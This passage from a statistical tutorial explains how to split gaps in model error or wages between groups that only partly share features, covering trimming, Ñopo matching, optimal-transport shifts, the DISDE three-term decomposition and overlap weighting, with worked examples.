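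Crump and colleagues applied the optimal rule to well-known data on a labor market program, where untreated people's earlier earnings were very different from participants'. The rule dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people. The estimate for the remaining people had a variance about 160,000 times smaller than an estimate for everyone, mainly because estimating the effect for everyone was practically impossible. Most studies of these data had estimated the effect on participants only, and the variance was 60% lower than that of the usual weighted estimate of that effect.

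The precise estimate describes only the remaining 312 people. Crump and colleagues don't claim that such a subgroup is of interest in itself, and they recommend reporting its estimate alongside the one for the full population. They defend trading representativeness for precision by comparing it to randomized experiments, whose participants are often unrepresentative too. *Practical Procedures to Deal with Common Support Problems in Matching Estimation* (Lechner and Strittmatter, 2017) tests common estimators in simulations modeled on real data. Lack of common support increased the error of all of them, and dropping the cases outside it usually helped, by an amount that depended on the procedure. *Testing Limited Overlap*, by Ma, Sasaki and Wang, proposes a formal test that an analyst can use before trimming, or afterwards to check whether enough overlap exists.

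In Example 2, trimming leaves a mean error rate of 0.133 in A and 0.217 in B. The gap among the remaining members is 0.083, which splits into a composition term of 0.033 and a conditional term of 0.05. Flachaire and Picard describe two ways to read such a result. In the first, the population has changed, and the analyst no longer tries to explain the original gap of 0.19. In the second, the analyst keeps the original population and assumes that the groups would have equal outcomes wherever A has no members. This sets r to 0.40, B's own error rate at level 4. The conditional term is then 0.03, which is 0.05 multiplied by the 60% of B who have counterparts, and the composition term is 0.16. In a study of discrimination, the second reading implies that people without a counterpart experience no discrimination.

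Reweighting can trim a sample without the analyst deciding to. To make A resemble B, the analyst gives each member of A the weight p_B(x)/p_A(x). As Modenesi notes, members of A with features that B lacks get a weight of zero. A has no members at level 4, so the reweighted sample represents only 60% of B. If the analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1, A's reweighted error rate is 0.167. Subtracting this from B's full mean of 0.29 gives a conditional term of 0.123, the same result as assuming that r is 0.167. That assumption is odd because A's error rate rises with the level and is already 0.20 at level 3.

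### Separate terms for unmatched members

Trimming leaves part of the original gap out of the analysis. Ñopo (2008), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, developed a method that accounts for all of it without predicting any missing outcomes. The analyst sorts everyone into cells of people with identical features. Members of A and B who share a cell are matched, and anyone in a cell with members of only one group is unmatched. Let m_A and m_B be the matched shares of the two groups. With A as the reference, and with both sums running over the common support, the four terms are

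matched conditional term = Σ [p_B(x)/m_B] [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

matched composition term = Σ [p_B(x)/m_B − p_A(x)/m_A] R_A(x)

unmatched B term = (1 − m_B) × (mean of unmatched B − mean of matched B)

unmatched A term = (1 − m_A) × (mean of matched A − mean of unmatched A)

The terms add up to the gap because a group's mean equals the mean of its matched members plus a correction for the unmatched ones. B's correction is the third term, and A's correction is subtracted because the gap subtracts A's mean.

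| Term | Calculation in Example 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Matched conditional | 0.217 − 0.167 | 0.050 |
| Matched composition | 0.167 − 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Unmatched B | 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.217) | 0.073 |
| Unmatched A | 0.40 × (0.133 − 0.05) | 0.033 |

The values add up to 0.19, apart from rounding. The unmatched members account for more than half of the gap, and the calculation uses only observable error rates. But the unmatched B term compares some members of B with others. It would be 0.073 whether r was 0 or 1, so it does not show whether level 4 is hard for the model in general or only for members of B.

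*Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (Fogel and Modenesi, 2024) gives the example of men who play professional football. A decomposition restricted to the common support would leave these men out. In Ñopo's method, their pay enters the term for unmatched men. In *The Gender Wage Gap in Peru 1986-2000*, Ñopo found that men earned 45% more than women on average. Differences in support accounted for 11 of the 45 percentage points, and differences in the distribution of features among matched workers accounted for 6. The other 28 were unexplained.

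Modenesi extended the method from averages to whole distributions by using whether a household's wealth is below a given amount as the outcome, and repeating the calculation for many amounts. Households outside the common support made up about 10% of the American data and contributed between 3% and 19% of the gap between black and white households, depending on the amount.

*Non-parametric decomposition and the choice of reference group*, a study of wages in 15 countries, points out that Ñopo's method still requires choosing a reference group. In Example 2 the choice does not affect the two matched terms, but only because B's error rate is 0.05 higher at both shared levels.

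Exact matching also becomes harder with every added feature. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, used a Swiss survey with records of 1.7 million employees, almost a third of the country's total. In the private sector, every woman had a male counterpart of the same management position, education and age group. When they matched on the ten features that best explained men's wages, 55% of the women had no counterpart. With all the recorded features, the figure was 89%. By then there were 844,100 possible cells for about 1.1 million private-sector employees, even though Strittmatter and Wunsch had grouped ages, years of service and some occupations to reduce the number. (With hundreds of features, a group classifier may separate two groups almost completely.)

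### Pairing nearby points

If A has no members at level 4, an analyst could compare B's members there with A's members at level 3. Chen and Xia make this idea precise with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between feature values. A coupling γ(x, x′) is a plan that states how much of A's share at x to pair with B's share at x′. Over all x′ it must add up to p_A(x), and over all x to p_B(x′). The shift in features is the lowest value, over all couplings, of

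Σ γ(x, x′) d(x, x′) + β Σ γ(x, x′) log [γ(x, x′) / (p_A(x) p_B(x′))]

The first sum is the average distance between paired points. The second is the relative entropy, which is zero if the pairing is random and grows as the plan becomes more selective. The number β sets how much it counts. Any β above zero guarantees a single best coupling, γ*, and Chen and Xia recommend a small value so that most pairs are close together. They then define the conditional shift as

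Σ γ*(x, x′) W₁(Y in A at x, Y in B at x′)

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that outcomes in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the absolute difference between the two rates. The calculation uses only points where the group in question has members, so the conditional shift is defined even if the supports do not overlap at all.

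This value cannot replace the conditional term, because the paired people have different features, and a difference between their outcomes can come from those features. The signed differences R_B(x′) − R_A(x) always average to the gap, because the coupling keeps each group's shares, so their absolute values average to at least as much. If the groups had identical error rates at every level and differed only in their shares, the conditional term would be zero, but Chen and Xia's measure, with errors as the outcome, would still be at least as large as the gap. The measure also depends on the distance d, for instance on how many years of age count as much as one year of schooling.

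Chen and Xia use the two shifts to limit a model's error in a new population, and apply the definition to labels rather than errors. With A as the training population and B as the new one, they prove that

error in B ≤ error in A + L_h L′ × feature shift + L × conditional shift

L_h is the fastest rate at which the model's prediction can change with the features. L′ and L are the corresponding rates for the loss as the prediction or the label changes. Both shifts are zero or positive, so the formula gives an upper bound on B's error and does not divide the gap into parts.

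In one test, Chen and Xia trained a model on 60 enzyme families to predict a temperature that reflects enzyme stability, then applied it to 120 other families. The estimated ceilings followed the actual errors closely and were mostly just above them. They conclude that models fail on this task because of a large conditional shift between families. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the ceiling, because the measured conditional shift can include effects of the features. Their estimator also compares individual labels, so it counts noise as shift. If the labels in both groups were coin flips, coded 0 and 1, the true conditional shift would be zero, but the estimate would be about 0.5. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is small when the features predict the label well.

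### People outside the common support

In Example 2, the conditional term on the common support is 0.05, and it describes 60% of each group. For the members of B at level 4, the difference from similar members of A is 0.40 − r, which could range from −0.60 to 0.40. The model also makes the most mistakes for these members of B, so an auditor who reports only the 0.05 leaves out the people with the most reason to ask. Stuart (2010) notes in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* that when the question concerns treated people, discarding untreated people who resemble none of them may be fine, but discarding treated people may change the group to which the results apply.

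Strittmatter and Wunsch ran a standard Blinder-Oaxaca regression on the Swiss data with and without employees who lacked counterparts on every feature, using the same control variables. Leaving those employees out reduced the unexplained pay gap by about 26%. The regression may have extrapolated badly for the women it later left out, or the women who remained may face a smaller gap, since the restriction increasingly removed women in lower-paying jobs. Strittmatter and Wunsch could not tell which, because nobody can estimate the unexplained gap for women who have no comparable men.

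Exact matching on all features gave an unexplained gap of 4.2% in the private sector. That figure applies only to the 11% of women who had a male counterpart, and the gap for the other 89% could be larger, smaller or zero. In the public sector, the raw gap fell from 13.9% to 4.5% when the sample shrank to the matched employees, so most of the difference in average pay there involved unmatched employees.

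More data would help match some of these people. The survey did not cover two thirds of Swiss employees, who may include men with the same job, hours and length of service as an unmatched woman. But no wage survey, however large, would find women to match with the men who play men's professional football.

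## The shared distribution and the three-term split

To split a gap between groups that only partly share their features, Cai and colleagues add a third feature distribution, S, which has mass only where both groups have members. Their method, DISDE (for "distribution shift decomposition"), goes from A's mean to B's mean by way of two means on S. With s(x) as the share of S at features x, these are

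mean of A on S = Σ s(x) R_A(x)

mean of B on S = Σ s(x) R_B(x)

Neither sum needs an outcome at features that a group lacks. The gap then has three terms:

A-to-S term = Σ s(x) R_A(x) − Σ p_A(x) R_A(x)

conditional term = Σ s(x) R_B(x) − Σ s(x) R_A(x)

S-to-B term = Σ p_B(x) R_B(x) − Σ s(x) R_B(x)

The A-to-S and S-to-B terms are both composition terms, since only the feature distribution changes within each. In the conditional term, the feature distribution stays at S and only the conditional means change. In the sum of the three terms, each mean on S appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel and leave B's mean minus A's mean.

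The three terms add up to the gap for any distribution S on the common support. If the groups have no feature values in common, no such S exists and the method does not apply. The outcome must also be an average over individual cases, so the method works for an overall error rate but not for the error rate of the worst-performing subgroup.

### A distribution that both groups cover

If one person in 10,000 in A has some feature, R_A(x) exists there, but the data say almost nothing about it. Cai and colleagues therefore want S to be dense where both groups are dense and thin where either group is thin. Their choice is

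s(x) ∝ p_A(x) p_B(x) / [p_A(x) + p_B(x)]

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst calculates the right-hand side at every feature value and divides by the total to make the shares add up to 1. Where A is much denser than B, the right-hand side is close to p_B(x), the density of the rarer group. Where the two densities are equal, it is half of their common value.

In Example 2, the expression is zero at level 1, where B has no members, and at level 4, where A has none. It is 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.133 at level 2 and 0.20 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.133 at level 3, so S has half its mass on each of these two levels. The mean of A on S is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the mean of B on S is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.20. In Example 1, the expression is 0.21 at both levels, so S again has half its mass on each, and the means on S are 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B.

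| Term | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A-to-S | 0.15 − 0.13 = 0.02 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Conditional | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 |
| S-to-B | 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06 | 0.29 − 0.20 = 0.09 |
| Gap | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The figures for Example 2 do not depend on r, the unknown error rate of A at level 4. They are closely related to Ñopo's four terms. The conditional term is 0.05, the same as Ñopo's matched conditional term. The A-to-S term combines the unmatched A term of 0.033 with half of the matched composition term, and the S-to-B term combines the unmatched B term of 0.073 with the other half. Ñopo's method needs cells of people with identical features, but S is equally well defined for continuous features.

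The six Berkeley departments are a real example, with men as group A, women as group B and department as the feature. The raw gap is about −14 percentage points. The A-to-S term is about −12, the conditional term about +2 and the S-to-B term about −4. The conditional term is women's average lead within departments. It is smaller than the 4 points found by weighting departments by all applicants, mainly because department A received 21% of all applications but has only 13% of the mass of S.

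### What a large value of each term means

Suppose the outcome is a model's loss, A is the training population and B is the population where the model will be used. A large A-to-S term means that the model's average loss is higher under the shared feature distribution S than under A's, using A's conditional mean loss for both. B may have more of the cases that were already hard in A, so reweighting A's data may be enough.

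A large S-to-B term means that B has many members whose features are rare or absent in A, and that the model does badly on them. Reweighting can't help much because A's data contain few or no such people. For the employment model trained in West Virginia, Cai and colleagues suggest surveying the demographic groups in Maryland that were rare in the training data. If the conditional term is large, the remedy is to collect new labels from B or add features.

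*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) adapts the split to market research in which a language model answers in place of consumers. Group A is the synthetic panel, group B is the company's real customers, and the outcome is an answer such as the intention to buy. If the panel has too many young urban shoppers, reweighting can correct the forecast. If the synthetic young urban shoppers are also keener to buy than the real ones, reweighting can't remove that error, and the company needs answers from real customers to correct it.

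Any of the terms can be negative. When the metric is a loss, a negative conditional term means the model does better on B than on A at shared features, or that the estimate is noisy. The two composition terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The name "composition" can be misleading for the S-to-B term. In Example 2, this term, like Ñopo's unmatched B term, does not depend on A's error rate at level 4. An auditor who reads it as a harmless difference in the mix of people may therefore overlook the worst treatment of B.

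### Why the comparison on S is like for like

Nobody can draw a sample from S, so an analyst weights the members of each group to make the group resemble S. A member of A with features x gets the weight s(x)/p_A(x), and a member of B with the same features gets s(x)/p_B(x). The weighted share of A at x is then p_A(x) × s(x)/p_A(x) = s(x), and the same cancellation gives s(x) for B. In Example 2, members of A get weights of 0, 1.25 and 2.5 at levels 1, 2 and 3, and members of B get weights of 2.5, 1.25 and 0 at levels 2, 3 and 4. Both weighted groups are half level 2 and half level 3.

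If people with the same features had the same average outcome in both groups, the weighted means would be equal, because both would average the same numbers in the same proportions. So when the weighted means differ, average outcomes must differ between the groups at some of the shared feature values, and differences in how the features are distributed cannot be the cause.

This holds only for the features in x, and the conditional term still includes the effect of any features left out of x. If the weighted means are equal, that is also weaker evidence than if they differ, because B could fare worse at some values of x and better at others, and these differences could cancel.

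Apart from a constant factor, the weight for a member of A is p_B(x) / [p_A(x) + p_B(x)]. This is the probability that a case with features x, drawn from an equal mix of the two groups, came from B. A group classifier can estimate it. Members of each group therefore count for most when their features are typical of the other group. Before rescaling, no weight exceeds 1, whereas the weight p_B(x)/p_A(x), which makes A resemble B itself, has no upper limit.

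### The overlap weights

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, arrived at almost the same distribution while looking for stable comparisons between groups of people. They multiply the feature density of the two groups pooled, f(x), by a function h(x) that the analyst chooses. The product f(x)h(x) defines the target population. To give both groups this feature distribution, the analyst weights each case in B by h(x)/e(x) and each case in A by h(x)/[1 − e(x)], where e(x) is the membership probability.

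Several familiar comparisons fit this scheme. With h(x) = 1 the target is everyone in the data. With h(x) = e(x) it is group B, which gives the conditional term of the two-term split with A as the reference. With h(x) = 1 − e(x) it is group A. Li and colleagues propose

h(x) = e(x) [1 − e(x)]

This gives the same weights as the reweighting version of Neumark's reference. A case in B gets weight 1 − e(x) and a case in A gets weight e(x), so each case counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the other group.

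To compare this target with S, let π be B's share of all the cases. The pooled density is f(x) = π p_B(x) + (1 − π) p_A(x), and e(x) = π p_B(x)/f(x). Substituting these gives

f(x) e(x) [1 − e(x)] = π (1 − π) p_A(x) p_B(x) / [π p_B(x) + (1 − π) p_A(x)]

If the groups are equally large, π is 1/2 and the right-hand side is proportional to p_A(x) p_B(x) / [p_A(x) + p_B(x)], so the overlap population is S.

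When the features are categories, the overlap weight for a category is n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of cases in that category from groups A and B. *A causal meta-analysis framework for clinical trials with unequal randomization ratios* points out that these are the Mantel–Haenszel weights, which medical statisticians routinely use to combine results across strata. With these weights, women come out about 2 points ahead across the Berkeley departments. This is close to the result with S because the two groups are fairly similar in size, with men making up 59% of the applicants.

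### The smallest variance

The overlap population allows the most precise comparison among all targets of the form f(x)h(x). As in the derivation of the trimming rule, the estimated difference at x has variance σ² / (n(x) e(x) [1 − e(x)]), where n(x) is the number of cases at x. An average of independent estimates is most precise when each is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. If σ² is the same everywhere, the weights are proportional to n(x) e(x) [1 − e(x)]. Because n(x) is proportional to the pooled density, these weights give the overlap population.

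Li and colleagues prove this for large samples, assuming that σ² is the same in both groups and at all feature values. They take the features in the sample as given and consider only the variance from individual outcomes. Error rates break the equal-variance assumption because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its mean. The variance is 0.09 at an error rate of 0.10 and 0.24 at 0.40. Li and colleagues expect the overlap weights to remain efficient when the variances differ moderately.

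Overlap weights can make the estimate much more precise. In one of their calculations, two equally large groups have a single, normally distributed feature, with group means two standard deviations apart. Weighting both groups to resemble everyone in the data makes the variance about 11.8 times that of the raw difference in means. Dropping cases with e(x) below 0.1 or above 0.9 reduces the factor to 2.9, and the overlap weights reduce it to 2.2. However, the three estimates concern different populations, so the most precise one may not be the one an analyst wants.

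### Exact balance

An estimated membership probability is never quite right, so weighted groups usually still differ a little in their features. But if the analyst estimates e(x) by logistic regression with an intercept, fitted as usual by maximum likelihood, the overlap weights give both groups exactly the same average for every feature in the regression, whatever the sample size.

The proof takes two lines. Let Z be 1 for a case in B and 0 for a case in A, and let ê be its estimated membership probability. For each feature x in the regression, maximum likelihood makes

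Σ x Z = Σ x ê

where the sums run over all cases. Subtracting Σ x Z ê from both sides gives

Σ x Z (1 − ê) = Σ x (1 − Z) ê

The left side is the weighted total of the feature in B, and the right side is the weighted total in A. The intercept gives the same equation with x = 1, so the total weights are also equal. The weighted averages are therefore equal too.

The result covers only averages. Two groups can have the same average age while one has many more very old members, unless the analyst also includes the square of age in the regression. Exact balance also does not show that the logistic model is correct, because the proof does not assume that it is.

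Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2009 survey of American medical spending, which covered 10,130 white and 1,522 Asian respondents and 29 features. Weighting both groups to resemble the combined population gave one Asian woman almost a third of the Asian group's total weight. Her body mass index of 55.4 was the highest among the Asian respondents, so she stood in for many heavy white respondents. Overlap weighting gave no respondent more than 0.08% of their group's total weight and made the average of each of the 29 features equal across the two groups. White respondents spent $2,772 more than Asian respondents on average, but only $1,302 more in the overlap population, so the two composition terms account for a little over half of the raw gap.

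### When one group is larger

When the groups differ in size, the overlap population moves away from S and toward the feature distribution of the smaller group. If B is very small, π is close to 0, and the overlap population is close to p_B(x).

Suppose that Example 1 has 900 cases from A and 100 from B. The overlap population is then 34% low level and 66% high level, close to B's 30% and 70%. The difference between the groups is 0.66 × 0.20 = 0.132, compared with 0.10 on S. With 100 cases from A and 900 from B, the difference would be 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.068, even though each group's shares and error rates are the same as before.

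S depends only on the two densities, so the number of cases from each group does not affect it. To get S from the pooled data when the sizes differ, Cai and colleagues replace the overlap weight by

e(x) [1 − e(x)] / ((1 − π) e(x) + π [1 − e(x)])

The denominator removes the effect of the group sizes. S no longer gives the smallest variance, but the increase can be modest. In the example with 900 and 100 cases, if the outcome variances are equal, the variance of the conditional term is about 11% higher on S than on the overlap population. An analyst can also keep the exact balance by giving each group the same total weight when fitting the logistic regression.

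*Integrating Randomized Controlled Trial and External Control Data Using Balancing Weights* (2025) calls a simple pool of two data sources a questionable target population, because its makeup depends on how many cases each source contributed. The overlap population has the same weakness. If a survey recruits extra members of a minority, the overlap estimate can change even if the groups themselves haven't. In a census, however, the group sizes are the real ones, and an analyst may want them to affect the estimate.

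### Why Neumark's unexplained part is smaller

For groups of equal size, Neumark's reference has a simple relation to S. Its weight on B's conditional mean is e(x), so the conditional term is

Σ p_B(x) [1 − e(x)] [R_B(x) − R_A(x)] + Σ p_A(x) e(x) [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

With equal sizes, e(x) is p_B(x) / [p_A(x) + p_B(x)]. The factors p_B(x) [1 − e(x)] and p_A(x) e(x) are then both equal to p_A(x) p_B(x) / [p_A(x) + p_B(x)], so the expression becomes

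Σ {2 p_A(x) p_B(x) / [p_A(x) + p_B(x)]} [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

The part in braces is proportional to s(x), but it does not add up to 1. Its total is the overlap mass,

c = Σ 2 p_A(x) p_B(x) / [p_A(x) + p_B(x)]

which is 1 if the groups have the same features and 0 if they have none in common. Therefore

Neumark's unexplained part = c × conditional term on S

In Example 1 the part in braces is 0.42 at each level, so c, the shrinkage factor 1 − R²_D, is 0.84. Neumark's unexplained part is therefore 0.84 × 0.10 = 0.084, as calculated earlier. The remaining 0.016 goes into Neumark's composition term, which is 0.096, while DISDE's two composition terms add up to 0.08. Flachaire and Picard show that the same kind of relation holds when the groups are unequal, but the difference is then averaged over the overlap population instead of S.

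The conditional term on S is an average difference per person in S. Neumark's unexplained part is smaller because it multiplies that average by c, the extent to which the groups overlap. If B's error rate were 0.20 higher than A's at every shared feature value and c were only 0.01, the conditional term on S would be 0.20 and Neumark's unexplained part would be 0.002. Readers could take the 0.20 as a difference established for everyone, or the 0.002 as a sign that the groups fare almost equally. Reporting c with either figure prevents these mistakes. In Example 2, the conditional term on S is 0.05, c is 0.53, and Neumark's unexplained part is 0.027.

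### Does S describe anyone?

Cai and colleagues themselves call S "a fictitious quantity". Medical statisticians have similar complaints about the overlap population. *How to perform prespecified subgroup analyses when using propensity score methods* describes it as "artificial" and less defined than the treated patients, and *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) notes that its exact makeup can be hard to describe. A difference of 0.05 on S is of limited use to someone who doesn't know who is in S.

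Li and colleagues reply that the overlap population is often the one of most interest. In medicine, it consists of patients who might plausibly receive either treatment, and their doctors most need evidence. This argument is weaker for groups such as races or states, because nobody chooses the group. For these, they argue instead that the alternatives can be less realistic. Asian respondents weighted to have the body mass index of white respondents would not resemble any actual Asian population. Overlap weights concentrate on people whose characteristics are common in both groups.

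A second, practical reply is to publish a table of the weighted features, like the table of participants in a clinical trial report, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*. The analyst can draw it up before looking at any outcomes and use it to decide whether the population is relevant. This answers much of the objection when there are a few dozen meaningful features. It helps less when the features are the pixels of an image, and even a good table of averages does not show which combinations of features are common.

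No table helps if the question is about all of B. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) objects that both trimming and overlap weights change the quantity under study, and proposes a way to keep the full target population. In Example 2, that would require a claim about r, which the data do not determine. DISDE keeps the full gap between the two real groups and uses S only as an intermediate point of comparison, but its conditional term still describes only the shared features.

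Lu and colleagues suggest also calculating the difference for the full population and treating a large disagreement between the two estimates as a warning that overlap may be poor, that the difference between the groups may vary with the features, or both. In the medical survey, white respondents spent $1,292 more than Hispanic respondents in the overlap population, but $512 more when Li and colleagues weighted both groups to resemble the full population. The standard errors were $161 and $359, so noise could also account for much of the disagreement.

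### Other choices of S

Nothing in the three-term identity requires the formula that Cai and colleagues chose. They give two alternatives with similar properties. One is

s(x) ∝ min{p_A(x), p_B(x)}

For groups of equal size, this is the weighting version of pairing each member of the rarer group with one member of the other. The second alternative, a trimmed sum, sets s(x) ∝ p_A(x) + p_B(x) where the smaller density is at least ε times the larger, and s(x) = 0 elsewhere. For equal groups and ε = 1/9, this keeps the cases with e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9, which is Crump and colleagues' rule of thumb.

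All three formulas give the same S in Examples 1 and 2, provided that ε is small enough to keep the shared levels. They can differ in a less symmetrical case. Suppose a feature has three levels, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in A and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in B, and B's error rate is higher than A's by 0, 0.05 and 0.20 at those levels.

| Choice of S | Mass at level 1 | Mass at level 2 | Mass at level 3 | Conditional term |
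|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_A p_B / (p_A + p_B) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.077 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| Trimmed sum, ε = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.085 |
| Trimmed sum, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.050 |

The first two rows are close because, before rescaling, p_A p_B / (p_A + p_B) always lies between min(p_A, p_B)/2 and min(p_A, p_B). The two formulas therefore can't give very different relative densities for S across feature values. The trimmed sum has no such bound. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 removes two levels at once and lowers the conditional term from 0.085 to 0.050.

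Li and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the spending difference between white and Hispanic respondents. The difference was $446 when they discarded cases with e(x) outside 0.01 to 0.99, and $1,247 when they discarded those outside 0.05 to 0.95. Cai and colleagues repeated their census experiments with the alternative formulas and got qualitatively similar splits, except with the trimmed sum. They advise against the trimmed sum because its result depends on an arbitrary threshold.

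So the choice of formula usually matters little if S changes smoothly with the densities, and for equal groups the minimum-variance result is a reason to prefer the first. Whether to compare the groups on S at all can matter much more. One of Flachaire and Picard's invented cases has groups of equal size and three feature values. At two of these values, the outcome is lower in B than in A by 1, and each value is four times as common in one group as in the other. At the third value, which 60% of each group has, the outcome is higher in B by 1. The conditional term in the two-term split is 0.20 with either group as the reference. On S it is 0.40, because S has 70% of its mass at the third value. In Example 1 the term on S lies between the values for the two references, but here it is larger than both.

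### Two sets of conditional means

The A-to-S term uses A's conditional means and the S-to-B term uses B's, so the same change in features can give the two terms different values. In Example 1, the share of people at the high level is 0.30 in A, 0.50 in S and 0.70 in B, so it rises by 0.20 in both terms. The error rate is higher at the high level than at the low level by 0.10 in A and by 0.30 in B, so the A-to-S term is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 and the S-to-B term is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06.

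The larger S-to-B term therefore does not show that B's problem lies in features that are rare in A. Half of the 0.08 interaction went into the S-to-B term and half into the conditional term. Cai and colleagues accept that the division between the two composition terms can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating them as qualitatively similar when diagnosing a model. Adding the two terms avoids having to divide them, but hides whether the difficult cases already occur in A's data.

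A split with one set of conditional means would be easier to interpret. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes this two-way split as standard and measures the effect of the features using the training population's conditional losses. Flachaire and Picard object that the corrected version of Neumark's method may give a result that matches no single reference outcome. The same objection applies to the conditional term on S when the groups are equally large.

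But using one reference for everybody requires outcomes that may not exist in the data. In Example 2, an analyst cannot use A's conditional means to move from S to B's features, because A has no members at level 4, or B's conditional means to move from A's features to S, because B has no members at level 1. Cai and colleagues' order is the only one that passes through S and uses each group's outcomes only at features that the group has. If the supports match, an analyst can also calculate the two-term split with each reference and see how far the conclusion depends on using both sets of conditional means.

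## Estimating the terms from data

The tables for Examples 1 and 2 list each group's share at every feature level, so the weights for S follow by arithmetic. In a real survey with twenty features, most combinations occur once or never, and an analyst cannot tabulate p_A(x) and p_B(x). DISDE does not need the two densities separately, because the weights depend only on their ratio. A group classifier estimates that ratio through the membership probability e(x):

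e(x) / [1 − e(x)] = π p_B(x) / [(1 − π) p_A(x)]

Here π is again B's share of all the cases.

### The algorithm

The procedure that Cai and colleagues give has six steps.

1. Average the outcome over the cases from A, and separately over the cases from B.
2. Calculate π by dividing the number of cases from B by the total number of cases.
3. Label every case from A as 0 and every case from B as 1, and train a classifier to predict the label from the features. Its output for a case with features x is the estimated membership probability ê(x).
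4. Give each case from A the weight w_A(x) = ê(x) / {(1 − π) ê(x) + π [1 − ê(x)]}, and each case from B the weight w_B(x) = [1 − ê(x)] / {(1 − π) ê(x) + π [1 − ê(x)]}.
5. Estimate the mean of A on S by Σ w_A(x) y / Σ w_A(x), where the sums run over the cases from A and y is a case's outcome. Do the same for B.
6. Put the four means in the order A, A on S, B on S, B, and subtract each from the next. The differences are the A-to-S term, the conditional term and the S-to-B term.

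Dividing by the total weight in step 5 cancels any constant factor in the weights, so you don't need to compute the constant that makes s(x) sum to 1.

Any classifier that outputs probabilities will work. Cai and colleagues used random forests for census data and logistic regression for satellite images. They train the classifier with logistic loss, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gave to a case's true group. This loss is lowest on average when the outputs equal the true membership probabilities. The weights are computed from these probabilities, so high accuracy alone is not enough.

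A case that is hard to classify gets a high weight. This is because if the classifier could easily mistake a member of A for a member of B, B has many people with the same features to compare that member with.

These weights are also much steadier than inverse-probability weights, which target everyone in the data and equal 1/[1 − e(x)] for a member of A and 1/e(x) for a member of B. If e(x) is 0.99 for some member of A and the classifier estimates 0.999, the inverse-probability weight jumps from 100 to 1,000. With groups of equal size, the DISDE weight for that member is proportional to ê(x), so it changes by less than 1%.

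*Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) simulates this problem with treated and untreated people. As the groups grew less alike, the share of people with e(x) outside 0.05 to 0.95 rose from 1.8% to 29.9%, and the largest inverse-probability weight rose on average from about 15 to 105. The typical error of an estimator that uses these weights roughly quadrupled, from 0.12 to 0.46, while that of residual-on-residual regression rose only from 0.10 to 0.14. Residual-on-residual regression predicts each person's outcome and treatment from the features, subtracts these predictions from the actual values, and regresses the outcome remainders on the treatment remainders. People whose treatment is easy to predict have small treatment remainders, so they have little influence on the estimate, much as they would with overlap weights.

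### Example 2 as a sample

Suppose an analyst has a sample of 1,000 members from each group in Example 2, with exactly the same proportion at each level as in the population. Members of A at levels 1, 2 and 3 have weights in the ratio 0 : 1 : 2, so the 400 at level 1 get zero weight, and the 200 at level 3 have the same total weight as the 400 at level 2.

Unequal weights reduce precision. If every outcome has variance σ², the weighted mean has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)². This equals σ² divided by the effective sample size,

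effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

A's effective sample size is 800² / (400 × 1² + 200 × 2²), or about 533. B's weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0 over levels 2 to 4, and its effective sample size is also about 533. The conditional term of 0.05 then has a standard error of about 0.023, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.096. The raw gap has a standard error of 0.017.

Now suppose the sample contains 9,000 members of A and 1,000 of B. The membership probability falls to 200/3,800 = 0.05 at level 2 and 400/2,200 = 0.18 at level 3. An analyst who used ê(x) and 1 − ê(x) as weights without the correction in step 4 would compare the groups on the overlap population, which has 37% of its mass at level 2 and 63% at level 3, instead of 50% at each. The conditional term would still be 0.05, but only because B's error rate is 0.05 higher at both levels. The A-to-S term would rise from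 0.05 to 0.063, and the S-to-B term would fall from 0.09 to 0.077. With the correction, A's weights are 0.37 at level 2 and 0.74 at level 3, which restores the 1:2 ratio.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), which also uses classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of shift, balances unequal groups by subsampling instead. In this example, subsampling would discard 8,000 members of A. The result would target S without any correction, but A's effective sample size would fall from 4,800 to 533, and the standard error of the conditional term would rise from 0.018 to 0.023.

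### Precision in large samples

Cai and colleagues prove that the estimated means on S are approximately normally distributed around the true ones when the sample is large, with a standard error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the total number of cases. The same holds for the three terms. Write θ for the mean of B on S, and let t be 1 for a case from B and 0 for a case from A. The error in the estimate of θ is then close to the average over all cases of

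ψ = {t w_B(x) [y − θ] + k [t − π] + e(x) w_B′(x) [R_B(x) − θ] [t − e(x)]} / D

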